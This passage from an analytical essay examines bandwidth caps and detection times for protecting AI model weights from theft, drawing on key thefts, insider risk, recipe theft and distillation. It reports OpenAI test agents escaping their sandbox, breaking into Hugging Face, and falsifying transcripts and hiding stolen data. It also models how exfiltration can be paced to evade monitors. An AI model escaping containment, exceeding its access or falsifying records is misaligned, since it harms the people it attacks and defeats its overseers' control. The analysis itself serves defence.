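| A 1 TB model | 8 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^14 | 800 days |

The times assume the thief can use every reply the site sends. But stealing the key requires far less access. About 21 replies of 450 words each are enough, and one accomplice could collect those in an afternoon.

Stricter monitoring barely helps protect a key. If it cut the hidden data to a tenth of that rate, the model would take 22 years to steal, but the key would still take only about 210 replies. Any limit strict enough to make a key slow to steal would also stop a service from working.

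A stolen encryption key helps only a thief who can get an encrypted copy of the weights from outside the boundary, but a stolen signing key lets a thief pose as a trusted user. A company's login system uses the signing key to sign the digital passes that let people into its services, so a thief who has the key can forge a pass. At an AI company, a forged pass might give the thief access to the weights, but the bandwidth cap would still slow the copying unless the pass also gave access to a copy outside the boundary.

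### The stolen Microsoft key

In 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, used a stolen signing key to read email hosted by Microsoft. It got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board.

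A bandwidth cap would have been nearly useless here. If the emails averaged 100 kilobytes each, the State Department's totaled 6 GB, which would have taken less than an hour and a half to send under a cap of 100 GB a day.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. After a major outage, Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand, and it had not yet automated the process, so the key still worked two years later. It should have opened only consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open government and business accounts too.

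The State Department detected the intruders on 15 and 16 June, about a month after the first known access. It had paid for extra logs and written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. Few other victims had those logs. Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion, and did not work out until 26 June that someone was forging authentication tokens with its key.

Nobody knows when the key was stolen, and the thieves may have had it for years before anyone noticed its use. Microsoft investigated 46 theories about how they had got it, and nine months after the discovery it still had no answer. It had publicly favoured the explanation that the key leaked in a snapshot of a crashed computer's memory, but it never found a snapshot containing the key, and it took more than six months to correct its account.

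An AI developer that loses an encryption key could be worse off than Microsoft was when Storm-0558 obtained its signing key. Storm-0558 had to present forged login tokens to Microsoft's servers, which left records and let Microsoft block the tokens by cancelling the key. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of a model can unlock it on a private computer, where the developer can't see it happen or prevent it by cancelling the key.

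States have also long tried to steal keys. Industry investigators link Storm-0558 to the 2011 theft of secrets from the security company RSA, whose login codes tens of millions of people used. These hackers have probably been stealing keys for longer than most AI developers have been defending theirs.

### Keys that stay in hardware

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends keeping keys in isolated systems and, where feasible, in hardware security modules, which use a key internally without releasing it. A thief who takes over a server could still use the module to decrypt the weights, but would then have to move terabytes of data out of the boundary instead of a 32-byte key. The modules therefore make a bandwidth cap more useful.

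This works only if every key that can unlock the weights stays in a hardware module. These modules are generally too slow to decrypt terabytes of data, so companies often use them to unlock a second key, which an ordinary server then uses to decrypt the weights. An intruder on that server may be able to read the second key from memory. The Board also accepts that traditional modules may not be practical at every scale.

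Thiergart and colleagues' draft would keep the keys in a protected part of the AI chip that the server can't access, and decrypt the weights only inside the chip. Today's chips fall short of that. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely partly on the server's main processor to keep their memory isolated. Manufacturers also don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks, and new protections take years to design into a chip.

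Replacing keys often helps in the meantime, and the Board gives monthly replacement as an example. For stored weights, the developer also has to destroy the old key before anyone steals it, because a backup stolen last year will still open with last year's key. The Board also wants cloud companies to log every access to their keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires, so that a company in Microsoft's position could find out what happened.

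### Copies in other hands

Encryption and caps protect only the copies a developer knows about. RAND counts leaks of models from Meta and Mistral, and both came from copies the developers had shared, so neither thief had to get past the developer's own defences. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer.

In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the head of the group behind the draft SL5 standard said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. She expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres. Until they do, someone who steals a laptop that holds the weights may not need to use the capped link. The restricted interfaces that RAND recommends would give researchers less reason to keep such copies.

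Cloud companies are harder to exclude, because a developer that rents their computers has to put the weights on them. The cloud company typically also owns the network equipment, so its staff may be able to change or bypass the cap.

### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accuses Anthropic of breaking its own safety policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. He argues that weights can be no safer than the data centres that hold them, and that Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, its staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thinks a competent team could then extract the weights without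 much difficulty.

Habryka didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. His main complaint was that Anthropic's practice didn't match its written promise.

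Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections everywhere it deployed its models and had made no exceptions for the cloud. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, gave a different answer. He said the policy didn't cover the attack Habryka described, because Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its promise in May 2025. He counted people at partner companies with authorised access as insiders, citing a CISA definition. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners.

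Habryka objected that almost everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as people with access to "systems that process model weights", and Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would expand this group from 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky answered that he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies were authorised to access the weights. He had meant only authorised people, and wasn't sure why the policy was worded more broadly. He guessed that the other people covered by that wording would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but he wasn't confident. He said he would push for clearer wording.

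Habryka has the better argument about the wording, since few readers would guess that a promise to stop corporate spies didn't cover a cloud company's executives. The argument about actual security is unresolved. Habryka inferred the weights' locations from the regions where Anthropic sold Claude, and admitted he wasn't very confident about how easily staff could take them. Anthropic gave no details that would let outsiders check its reply.

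For state attackers, the number of people who can reach the machines matters more than how the policy classifies them. A foreign intelligence service that can recruit a technician doesn't need an executive's approval. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working for such a service.

| People with access | Chance of at least one recruit | Chance of at least two |
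|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 59% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 80% |

A rule that requires two people to be present helps far more when few people have access. The danger is lower than the last column shows if two recruits work at different sites or on different shifts, and higher if a service uses its first recruit to find a second.

### Hosting a model without trusting the host

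Confidential computing could make the number of staff matter less. A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic discusses using it to protect a model running on a service provider's machines. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip has to prove which software it is running before it receives the key. A technician who removed a drive would have only an encrypted copy.

Habryka noted that most of the paper's measures were not yet standard practice in data centres, and took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's own suppliers fell short. That is a guess, since Anthropic could have published the paper to encourage the whole industry. But the chips' weakness against physical attack is a serious problem, because a cloud company's staff are best placed to tamper with them.

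A developer can also move its most valuable models into buildings designed to keep nearly everyone out. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites that would meet SL5 and says developers could build them now with proven technology, although RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. The sites use data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, and strictly separate the parts of the system. They also restrict physical access, limit outside connections and keep the software fixed. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that these restrictions make them unsuitable for many other uses.

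## Stealing training recipes instead of weights

A developer that kept its weights in such a building would still employ people who know how to make the next model. Sceptics argue that a capable rival would steal this knowledge, the training recipe, instead. A bandwidth cap does almost nothing to slow that theft, because the recipe can fit in a document or in someone's head. Whether a rival would prefer the recipe depends mostly on how many chips it has and how soon it wants results.

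### What counts as a recipe

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the problem in a companion to RAND's 2024 work on weights. They use "algorithmic insights" to mean new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The term covers how to design and train a model, improve it after the main training run, and run it faster or more cheaply. It excludes weights, raw training data, computing hardware and general knowledge that is already public.

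Some of these insights are tricks that a researcher could explain in a few sentences. Others are whole training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code, but even those are tiny compared with weights. A pipeline with 50,000 lines of 50 characters each would take up 2.5 MB. Under a cap of 2.7 GB a day, a thief would need about a year to steal a 1 TB model but only 80 seconds to steal that code.

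Small insights can be as valuable as larger ones. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is one of the most important insights in the field. Experts at a RAND workshop said that an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

### How recipes leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors. They took 38 from RAND's list for weights and added six:

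- drawing secrets out of employees in seemingly innocent conversation
- learning them from former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

A photograph of a whiteboard may be all someone needs to steal a training recipe, but it is at best a small step in the much longer operation of stealing weights.

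Twenty specialists judged which attacks were feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker. They rated attacks through people, and through other weaknesses in how a company manages its staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class, even amateurs. Employees can also reveal secrets without realising it, in conference talks or casual conversation.

These ratings are the opinions of only twenty experts. Each gave a yes-or-no answer, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score means that most of the experts thought an attack was feasible, not that it would be easy. Only one of them was an expert in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge whether an employee could be made to talk than how much of a working recipe the thief would learn.

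A company's own AI tools can also leak secrets. A coding assistant with access to all the company's code may show a technique to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract source code and passwords from private projects.

### Guarding know-how and guarding a file

RAND expects developers at SL2 and above to keep weights only on servers, never on laptops, which rules out whole categories of attack. Recipes are much harder to confine because researchers need them in their code, documents and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think complete isolation may be impossible.

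Their main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the second of their five levels, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third adds formal compartments with access lists. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets a job at the company should learn about only one area. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work on them remotely, and some staff might live on site.

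Such rules make research harder because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures would be necessary against the most capable states and very costly, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

A developer that thinks thieves are more likely to target its weights than its recipes could reasonably protect the weights at level four and the recipes at level two. But a rival that could use either would then have an obvious reason to steal the recipes. Protecting the weights still helps somewhat to keep the recipes secret, because a thief can work out some of a developer's techniques by studying its weights.

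### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft of AI know-how involved an employee with ordinary access. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, worked on the software that runs the company's AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

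Ding copied the files' contents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He spread the uploads over almost a year. If the files averaged 1 MB each, they totaled about 1 GB, which would take less than 15 minutes to send under a cap of 100 GB a day.

The files described Google's custom AI chips, the machines built around them, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case mostly explained how to build and run the equipment that trains models, so they weren't a training recipe in the narrow sense, and none of them were model weights.

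Less than a month after the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to evidence described in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

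Google first caught Ding over a later upload. On 2 December 2023, while in China, he sent more files to a second personal account, and Google detected it within six days. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, but he didn't mention the earlier files.

Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. Only then did it search his network history and find the uploads, 587 days after the first one. Security footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

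In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. The theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network.

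The case strongly supports the sceptics on detection. Google was recording file transfers, but nobody reviewed the records until a tip came in about Ding's other job. The judge's ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, so a trained spy could presumably do better.

The Ding case is weaker evidence about what a state would choose to steal. Ding took documents that his job let him read and that suited the company he wanted to start. He also had to look for investors before he could build anything from the documents, while someone who had stolen a finished model would not need to raise as much money.

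### What each prize is worth

Stolen weights immediately give a thief a single working model, which loses value as better ones appear. A stolen recipe can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. Stealing this method before it was published would not have given a thief a working model, but it could have made each model they trained later much more useful.

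They also cite an estimate of how quickly methods improve. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate:

**reduction in computing = 2^(months ahead ÷ 8)**

A recipe two years ahead of a rival's own methods would therefore cut the computing the rival needs to an eighth. Suppose the rival would otherwise need 10^26 operations to train a model and has 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about the rate of an Nvidia H100 in a large training run. The stolen recipe would shorten the run from 289 days to 36.

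More recent evidence also suggests that methods matter a great deal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

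Anthropic guards such knowledge closely. It let outside evaluators see internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Information short enough to fit in a public report would get through any bandwidth cap that still allowed normal work.

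The eightfold saving is probably too high for most thieves, because part of the historical improvement came from better training data, which a thief who steals the recipes may not get. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public recipes and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, while better recipes cut it by a factor of only 3.7. At that pace, two years of better recipes would save a factor of about 1.5 instead of eight.

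The largest test used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 in the example above. It covered only the first stage of training and couldn't include secret methods. The result may not hold for frontier models, but it is a good reason to doubt that a thief could get the whole saving from a few documents.

A cap may protect training data better than it protects weights. At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion-parameter model trains on 20 trillion tokens, or 40 TB at two bytes each. Under a cap of 100 GB a day, copying that data would take 400 days, or 72 if the thief could compress it to 18% of its size, as Rinberg and colleagues did with chatbot replies. The cap helps only if the developer keeps the data inside the boundary. A thief who knows how the developer selects and cleans its data may also be able to rebuild much of it from public sources.

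Many methods also work better in bigger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A technique might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A thief with few chips would gain little from stealing such a technique.

This complicates the claim by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that stolen insights can help a country make up for a hardware shortage. A recipe could be very valuable to a country that has many chips but fewer than its rivals, and nearly useless to a group that has almost none.

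The Chinese company DeepSeek shows that good methods can save a lot of computing but still require a lot of hardware. Its models competed with leading American ones on several tests after using about a tenth as much computing. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for one final training run, but that left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimated that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A thief with a good recipe could skip some of the experiments, but would still need enough chips and skilled engineers to make the methods work. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

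Recipes can lose their value too. Some give an advantage for only a few weeks before another developer discovers the same thing, while others stay valuable for years.

### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can also learn from a model without stealing its weights or recipe. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot (the maker of Kimi K3), of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale.

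A cap on outbound bandwidth doesn't stop distillation, because distillation uses answers that the developer intends to send out. Anthropic reported distillation campaigns totaling 16 million exchanges. If the replies averaged 450 words, they came to about 43 GB of text, which a site sending out 1 TB a day would transmit in about an hour. Developers have to rely on other measures, such as limits on individual accounts and checks for suspicious groups of customers.

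| | Weights | Recipe | Answers for distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival gets | A working model | Methods for this model and later ones | Examples to imitate |
| What else it needs | Hardware to run the model | Many chips, data and skilled engineers | Its own model, chips to train it, and many accounts |
| Example size | 1 TB | 2.5 MB | 43 GB |
| Time to send under a cap of 100 GB a day | 10 days | 2 seconds | 10 hours |

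Distillation reduces the incentive to steal a model that is already on sale. A company that can make a good imitation from the model's ordinary answers gains less by stealing the original, and a break-in carries a greater risk of prosecution than opening accounts under false names. But outsiders can't distil a model that only its developer can use, so a rival still has to steal something.

Keeping a model's intermediate reasoning inside the boundary, as Greenblatt suggests, probably also makes distillation less effective, because the text that still leaves reveals less.

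### Who would still want the weights

Supporters of caps can reply that most attackers couldn't afford to use a stolen recipe. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. Even if the recipe cut that to an eighth, the run would still cost $17 million, many times the $1 million that RAND assumes a crime syndicate might spend on an operation. At RAND's estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens, the same $1 million could buy at least 200 billion tokens from a stolen model.

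Weights are also more useful than a training recipe to anyone in a hurry. Someone planning a cyberattack for next month can't wait for a training run that would take 36 days even with 10,000 chips and no delays. A bandwidth cap that adds 30 days to the theft might spoil that attacker's plan, but it might make little difference to a state planning years ahead.

Small groups may still want some recipes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that methods for improving a finished model are relatively cheap to apply, so a small team could use stolen ones to make a publicly available model more dangerous. Capable open models make this easier because the team doesn't need to steal weights as well.

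The reply is weakest for the large states that worry developers most. They can pay for big training runs and can usually wait, so a recipe may be worth more to them than any one model. They also have the spies to steal it, and they could go after the weights as well. A state such as North Korea, with skilled hackers but few advanced chips, has a much stronger reason to want the weights.

Large states may come to value weights more as models do more of the AI research. A state that stole a model good enough to invent new training methods would have a working model immediately, and could run many copies of it to develop its own recipes for better ones. Thiergart and colleagues designed their tightly capped enclave mainly for a company close to building such a model.

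## The detection and response speeds that make the delay worth having

A thief who does go after the weights has to finish copying them before the defenders close the link. A cap is worth having if it makes the copying last longer than the defenders need:

**transfer time > detection time + decision time + time to cut the link**

Detection time runs from the start of the copying to the first alarm. Response time is the time staff take to agree that the alarm justifies closing the link (decision time), plus the time needed to cut it.

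If a 4 TB model sits behind a cap of 1 TB a day, a thief who uses the whole allowance needs 4 days to copy it out. A thief who uses a tenth of the allowance needs 40 days, or 10 if the weights are first shrunk to a quarter of their size. If the defenders take three days to raise an alarm, a day to decide and an hour to close the link, they close it an hour after the 4-day theft finishes, but well before either of the slower ones would.

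### How good detection has to be

Defenders can't promise to raise an alarm by a particular day, but they can try to estimate their chance of catching a thief on any given day. Brown and colleagues' formula for the thief's chance of success can be turned round to show how high that daily chance has to be. To hold the thief to a 5% chance of success:

**daily chance needed = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ days)**

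The formula assumes that the link closes as soon as anyone detects the theft. The last column of the table allows two days for the response.

| Transfer time | Daily chance of detection needed | Median time to detection | Daily chance needed with a two-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% | Under 6 hours | Impossible |
| 4 days | 53% | 22 hours | 78% |
| 10 days | 26% | 2.3 days | 31% |
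| 30 days | 9.5% | 7 days | 10% |
| 100 days | 3% | 23 days | 3% |

As a rule of thumb, defenders have to catch half of all thieves in the first quarter of the transfer. A slow response ruins the defenders' chances when a loose cap lets the transfer finish in a day or two, but it hardly matters when a tight cap stretches the transfer to 100 days. A developer with a loose cap should therefore work on responding faster, while one with a tight cap gains more from better detection.

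If copying the weights made a thief no easier to find than the spies in Mandiant's cases, the transfer would have to take about 530 days to limit the thief's chance of success to 5%. For a 4 TB model, that means a cap of less than 8 GB a day.

Even a 5% chance of theft may be too high for a model that many attackers want. Twenty independent attempts at 5% each would give a 64% chance of at least one success, although each failure would warn the developer. Reducing the chance that a single 10-day theft succeeds to 1% would require a 37% daily chance of detection.

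### The thief's best speed

The derivation below replaces Brown and colleagues' fixed daily chance of detection with a risk that depends on the thief's share of the permitted traffic. Its inputs are invented, not measured.

Suppose the daily risk grows as some power, n, of the share:

**daily risk = k × share^n**

Here k is the risk for a thief who uses the whole allowance. It is a rate, so it can be more than 1. If k is 1, such a thief has a 63% chance of being caught within a day. The theft lasts size ÷ (cap × share) days. Multiplying the daily risk by the number of days gives the total risk, and the thief's chance of finishing falls exponentially as that total rises:

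**chance of success = exp(−k × (size ÷ cap) × share^(n−1))**

The thief's best speed depends on whether n is above or below 1. The table uses the 4 TB model, the 1 TB daily cap and k = 1.

| Share of traffic used | Days needed | Success if n = 0.5 | Success if n = 1 | Success if n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 40 | Under 0.001% | 1.8% | 67% |
| 1% | 400 | Practically none | 1.8% | 96% |

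If n is below 1, the thief should send data as fast as the cap allows. The value of n is below 1 when alarms react mainly to the thief's presence, such as a connection to an unfamiliar address, so that sending more data over the same connection adds little risk. The chance of success then depends on the size of the cap. Halving the cap to 500 GB a day would cut that chance from 1.8% to 0.03%.

If n is above 1, as it tends to be for statistical monitoring, the thief should be patient, and the main limit on that patience is how quickly the model loses its value.

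A tighter cap still helps a lot against a patient thief with a deadline. If n is 2 and the thief must finish within 40 days, the chance of success is 67%. Halving the cap forces the thief to use twice the share, and the chance falls to 20%. Halving it again cuts the chance to 0.2%. These figures assume that the developer also shrinks its legitimate traffic, perhaps by compressing replies, so that a given share stands out as much as before.

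Real thieves also run some risk every day for reasons unrelated to volume, such as an auditor finding an account that shouldn't exist. If b is that background risk and n is 2, there is a best speed between rushing and crawling:

**best share = √(b ÷ k)**

Mandiant's espionage cases imply a b of about 0.57% a day. With a k of 1, the thief does best by using 7.5% of the traffic, which takes 53 days and succeeds 55% of the time. To cut the thief's chance of success to 5%, the developer would need a cap of 200 GB a day, or 50 GB if the thief can shrink the file to a quarter of its size. Under these assumptions, halving the cap reduces the thief's chance of success as much as making the volume alarm four times as sensitive.

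A k of 1 favors the thief, because a service that lost all its outbound capacity would hear from its customers within minutes. If k is 100, staff typically notice a complete takeover in ten minutes. The thief's best chance under the original cap of 1 TB a day then falls to 0.2%, though it is still 22% with a shrunken file. These figures assume that the alarm follows the same square law even when the thief's share is below 1%, where ordinary changes in demand might hide the thief completely.

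### Measured times to detect and contain

Published averages for detection and response times look bad for defenders. IBM's yearly survey found that companies took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, 183 to identify it and 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). A thief using a tenth of a 1 TB daily cap would copy a 4 TB model in 40 days, so a developer that took 64 days to respond would lose the model even if it raised an alarm in the first minute.

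Containing a breach usually involves far more than closing one link. A company may have to find every machine the intruder touched, replace passwords and rebuild servers. But a weight theft fails if the outflow stops before the copy is complete, even if the clean-up takes months.

The sample also leaves out the defenders who did best. Alston Privacy (2026) describes it as 602 organisations that had a data security incident between March 2025 and February 2026. An attack stopped before any data left may not have counted as an incident. IBM's figures are means, which a few very long cases can raise, while Mandiant's 14 days is a median.

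IBM, CrowdStrike and Google, which owns Mandiant, all sell security products and advice, so they gain when companies worry about slow responses. None of them publishes how long trained staff take to close a metered link when the meter shows an unexplained outflow, which is the number a developer most needs.

### How long it took to stop OpenAI's agents

The best recent evidence about an AI company's response times comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. Some of the AI agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

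Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had shared a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. Greenblatt had proposed upload limits two years earlier. The three studied the agents' behaviour up to 13 July but not OpenAI's response, so the response times below are the companies' own figures.

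| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning inside OpenAI's research network; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first read internal data from a Hugging Face server |
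| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face, after its staff cut network access |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual account activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the tests |

Most of these times come from OpenAI's technical report. The time of the last action comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

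OpenAI therefore took about 11.5 days to raise the alarm that led it to act, and another 5.6 hours to begin stopping the agents. Suppose a thief had started copying a 4 TB model under a 1 TB daily cap when those agents reached the internet. A thief using the whole cap would have finished on 12 July, a week before the alarm. One using a tenth of the cap, but shrinking the file to a quarter of its size, would have finished on 18 July, about 36 hours before the alarm. Only a thief who used a tenth of the cap without shrinking the file would have still been copying when OpenAI responded, with 1.2 TB taken.

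The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. The agents weren't moving terabytes, so a volume alarm would have had little to detect. Their activity had also dropped sharply by the end of 13 July, and new activity triggered the 19 July alert. A developer would presumably also watch the machines that hold its weights more closely than it watches a test environment.

OpenAI had more trouble interpreting its alarms than raising them. Before the June alert, agents had found a way to reach the internet, and an internal team had seen some of this in late May. Responders linked the June activity to the agents' message board and a test run, but the on-call staff let the run continue. Incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board even after the shutdown on 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several warnings that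 OpenAI missed or did not act on.

OpenAI also took a while to understand what it had found. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it learned that its own agents were behind the breach only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and heard that they had already been cancelled. But OpenAI had begun stopping the tests the day before.

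If thieves were taking weights at 1 TB a day, only about 230 GB, or 6% of a 4 TB model, would leave in the 5.6 hours between the alert and the first shutdowns. The delay was much more dangerous for small secrets. Less than three hours after the alert, the agents used stolen login credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Before the responders stepped in, the agents had also taken over an underlying server and created an administrator account.

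### Alerts over a weekend

Hugging Face was faster. Its staff cut the agents off about 58 hours after the agents first read internal data, even though 11 July was a Saturday. In that time, a thief using all of a 1 TB daily cap would have copied 2.4 TB. That is less than a 4 TB model, but more than enough for one compressed to a quarter of that size.

The response could probably have started sooner. SANS, a security training organisation, writes that Hugging Face's systems raised alerts during the attack, but at too low a severity, so nobody on call was paged. According to noze, several security systems had detected parts of the intrusion, but nothing had linked them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one pages someone within minutes on any day of the week (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

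A cap would have done little to protect the private dataset that the agents downloaded, which was only 731 MB.

The agents also left unreliable records, which is another reason to measure traffic on the cable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale. At Hugging Face, the agents had disguised the data they stole, so a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

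### Which caps are tight enough

Given how long defenders take to detect and respond to a theft, we can also calculate the loosest bandwidth cap that would prevent the thief from getting the whole model. The table assumes the thief uses the whole allowance.

| Time the defenders take | Where the figure comes from | Cap needed for a 4 TB model | Cap needed if the thief shrinks it to 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
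| 1 hour | OpenAI's new targets for responding | 96 TB a day | 24 TB a day |
| 5.6 hours | OpenAI on 19 July, from alert to first shutdowns | 17 TB a day | 4.3 TB a day |
| 2.4 days | Hugging Face, from first data read to last action | 1.7 TB a day | 420 GB a day |
| 11.7 days | OpenAI, from internet access to first shutdowns | 340 GB a day | 85 GB a day |
| 247 days | IBM's average breach | 16 GB a day | 4 GB a day |

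The top two rows count only response time, so they apply only if an alarm goes off as soon as the copying starts. In that case, a very loose cap would be enough. Detection usually takes most of the time, so it determines how tight the cap has to be.

A public service with a cap of 1 TB a day would keep both models at the speeds in the top two rows. At Hugging Face's speed, it would keep the full-size model but lose the shrunken one, and at OpenAI's July speed it would lose both. A research site with a cap of 72 GB a day would keep both even if its staff took 11.7 days, but not if they took as long as the average company in IBM's data.

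These are single cases and averages, and some thefts will take longer than average to find, so a developer that expects to need 2.4 days would be unwise to set a cap that gives it exactly that. Under the earlier rule of thumb, keeping the chance of losing the model to 5% requires a transfer that lasts more than four times the median detection time, plus the time to respond.

### Closing the link automatically

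Automation can cut decision time to almost nothing. Suppose a site normally sends out 1 TB a day, and a meter closes the link whenever outbound traffic rises 10% above the expected level. A thief could then add at most about 100 GB a day without tripping the meter. Stealing the 4 TB model would take about 40 days, or 10 if the thief shrank it first, however loose the cap was.

An automatic cut-off therefore prevents thefts that are too fast for people to stop, and leaves people to find the slow ones. It doesn't help against a thief who hides stolen data in ordinary replies, and replay checks produce too many false flags for a single flag to justify closing a link.

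False alarms are the main cost. A meter that checks the traffic every minute makes about 525,000 checks a year. If one check in 100,000 wrongly shuts the service down, that happens about five times a year. Suppose each stoppage lasts an hour and the service earns $10 billion a year, or about $1.1 million an hour. The false alarms would cost around $6 million a year, plus whatever the developer lost from customers who left.

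That is a good price if it lowers the yearly chance of losing a model worth $1 billion by more than 0.6 percentage points. A company might still refuse to pay, since it bears only part of the harm from a theft. Staff would also be tempted to raise the threshold after the second or third false alarm. A thief who understood this could set off alarms on purpose and start copying once staff had raised the threshold.

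Slowing the link disrupts service much less than closing it. If the alarm goes off six hours into a full-speed theft, 250 GB has already left. If the meter then automatically lowers the limit from 1 TB to 100 GB a day, the thief needs another 37 days for the rest of a 4 TB model, or 7.5 days for the rest of a 1 TB copy. The developer could keep serving at least some customers during the investigation by switching to the terse, compressed replies that Rinberg and colleagues tested, which were only 3–4% of the original size.

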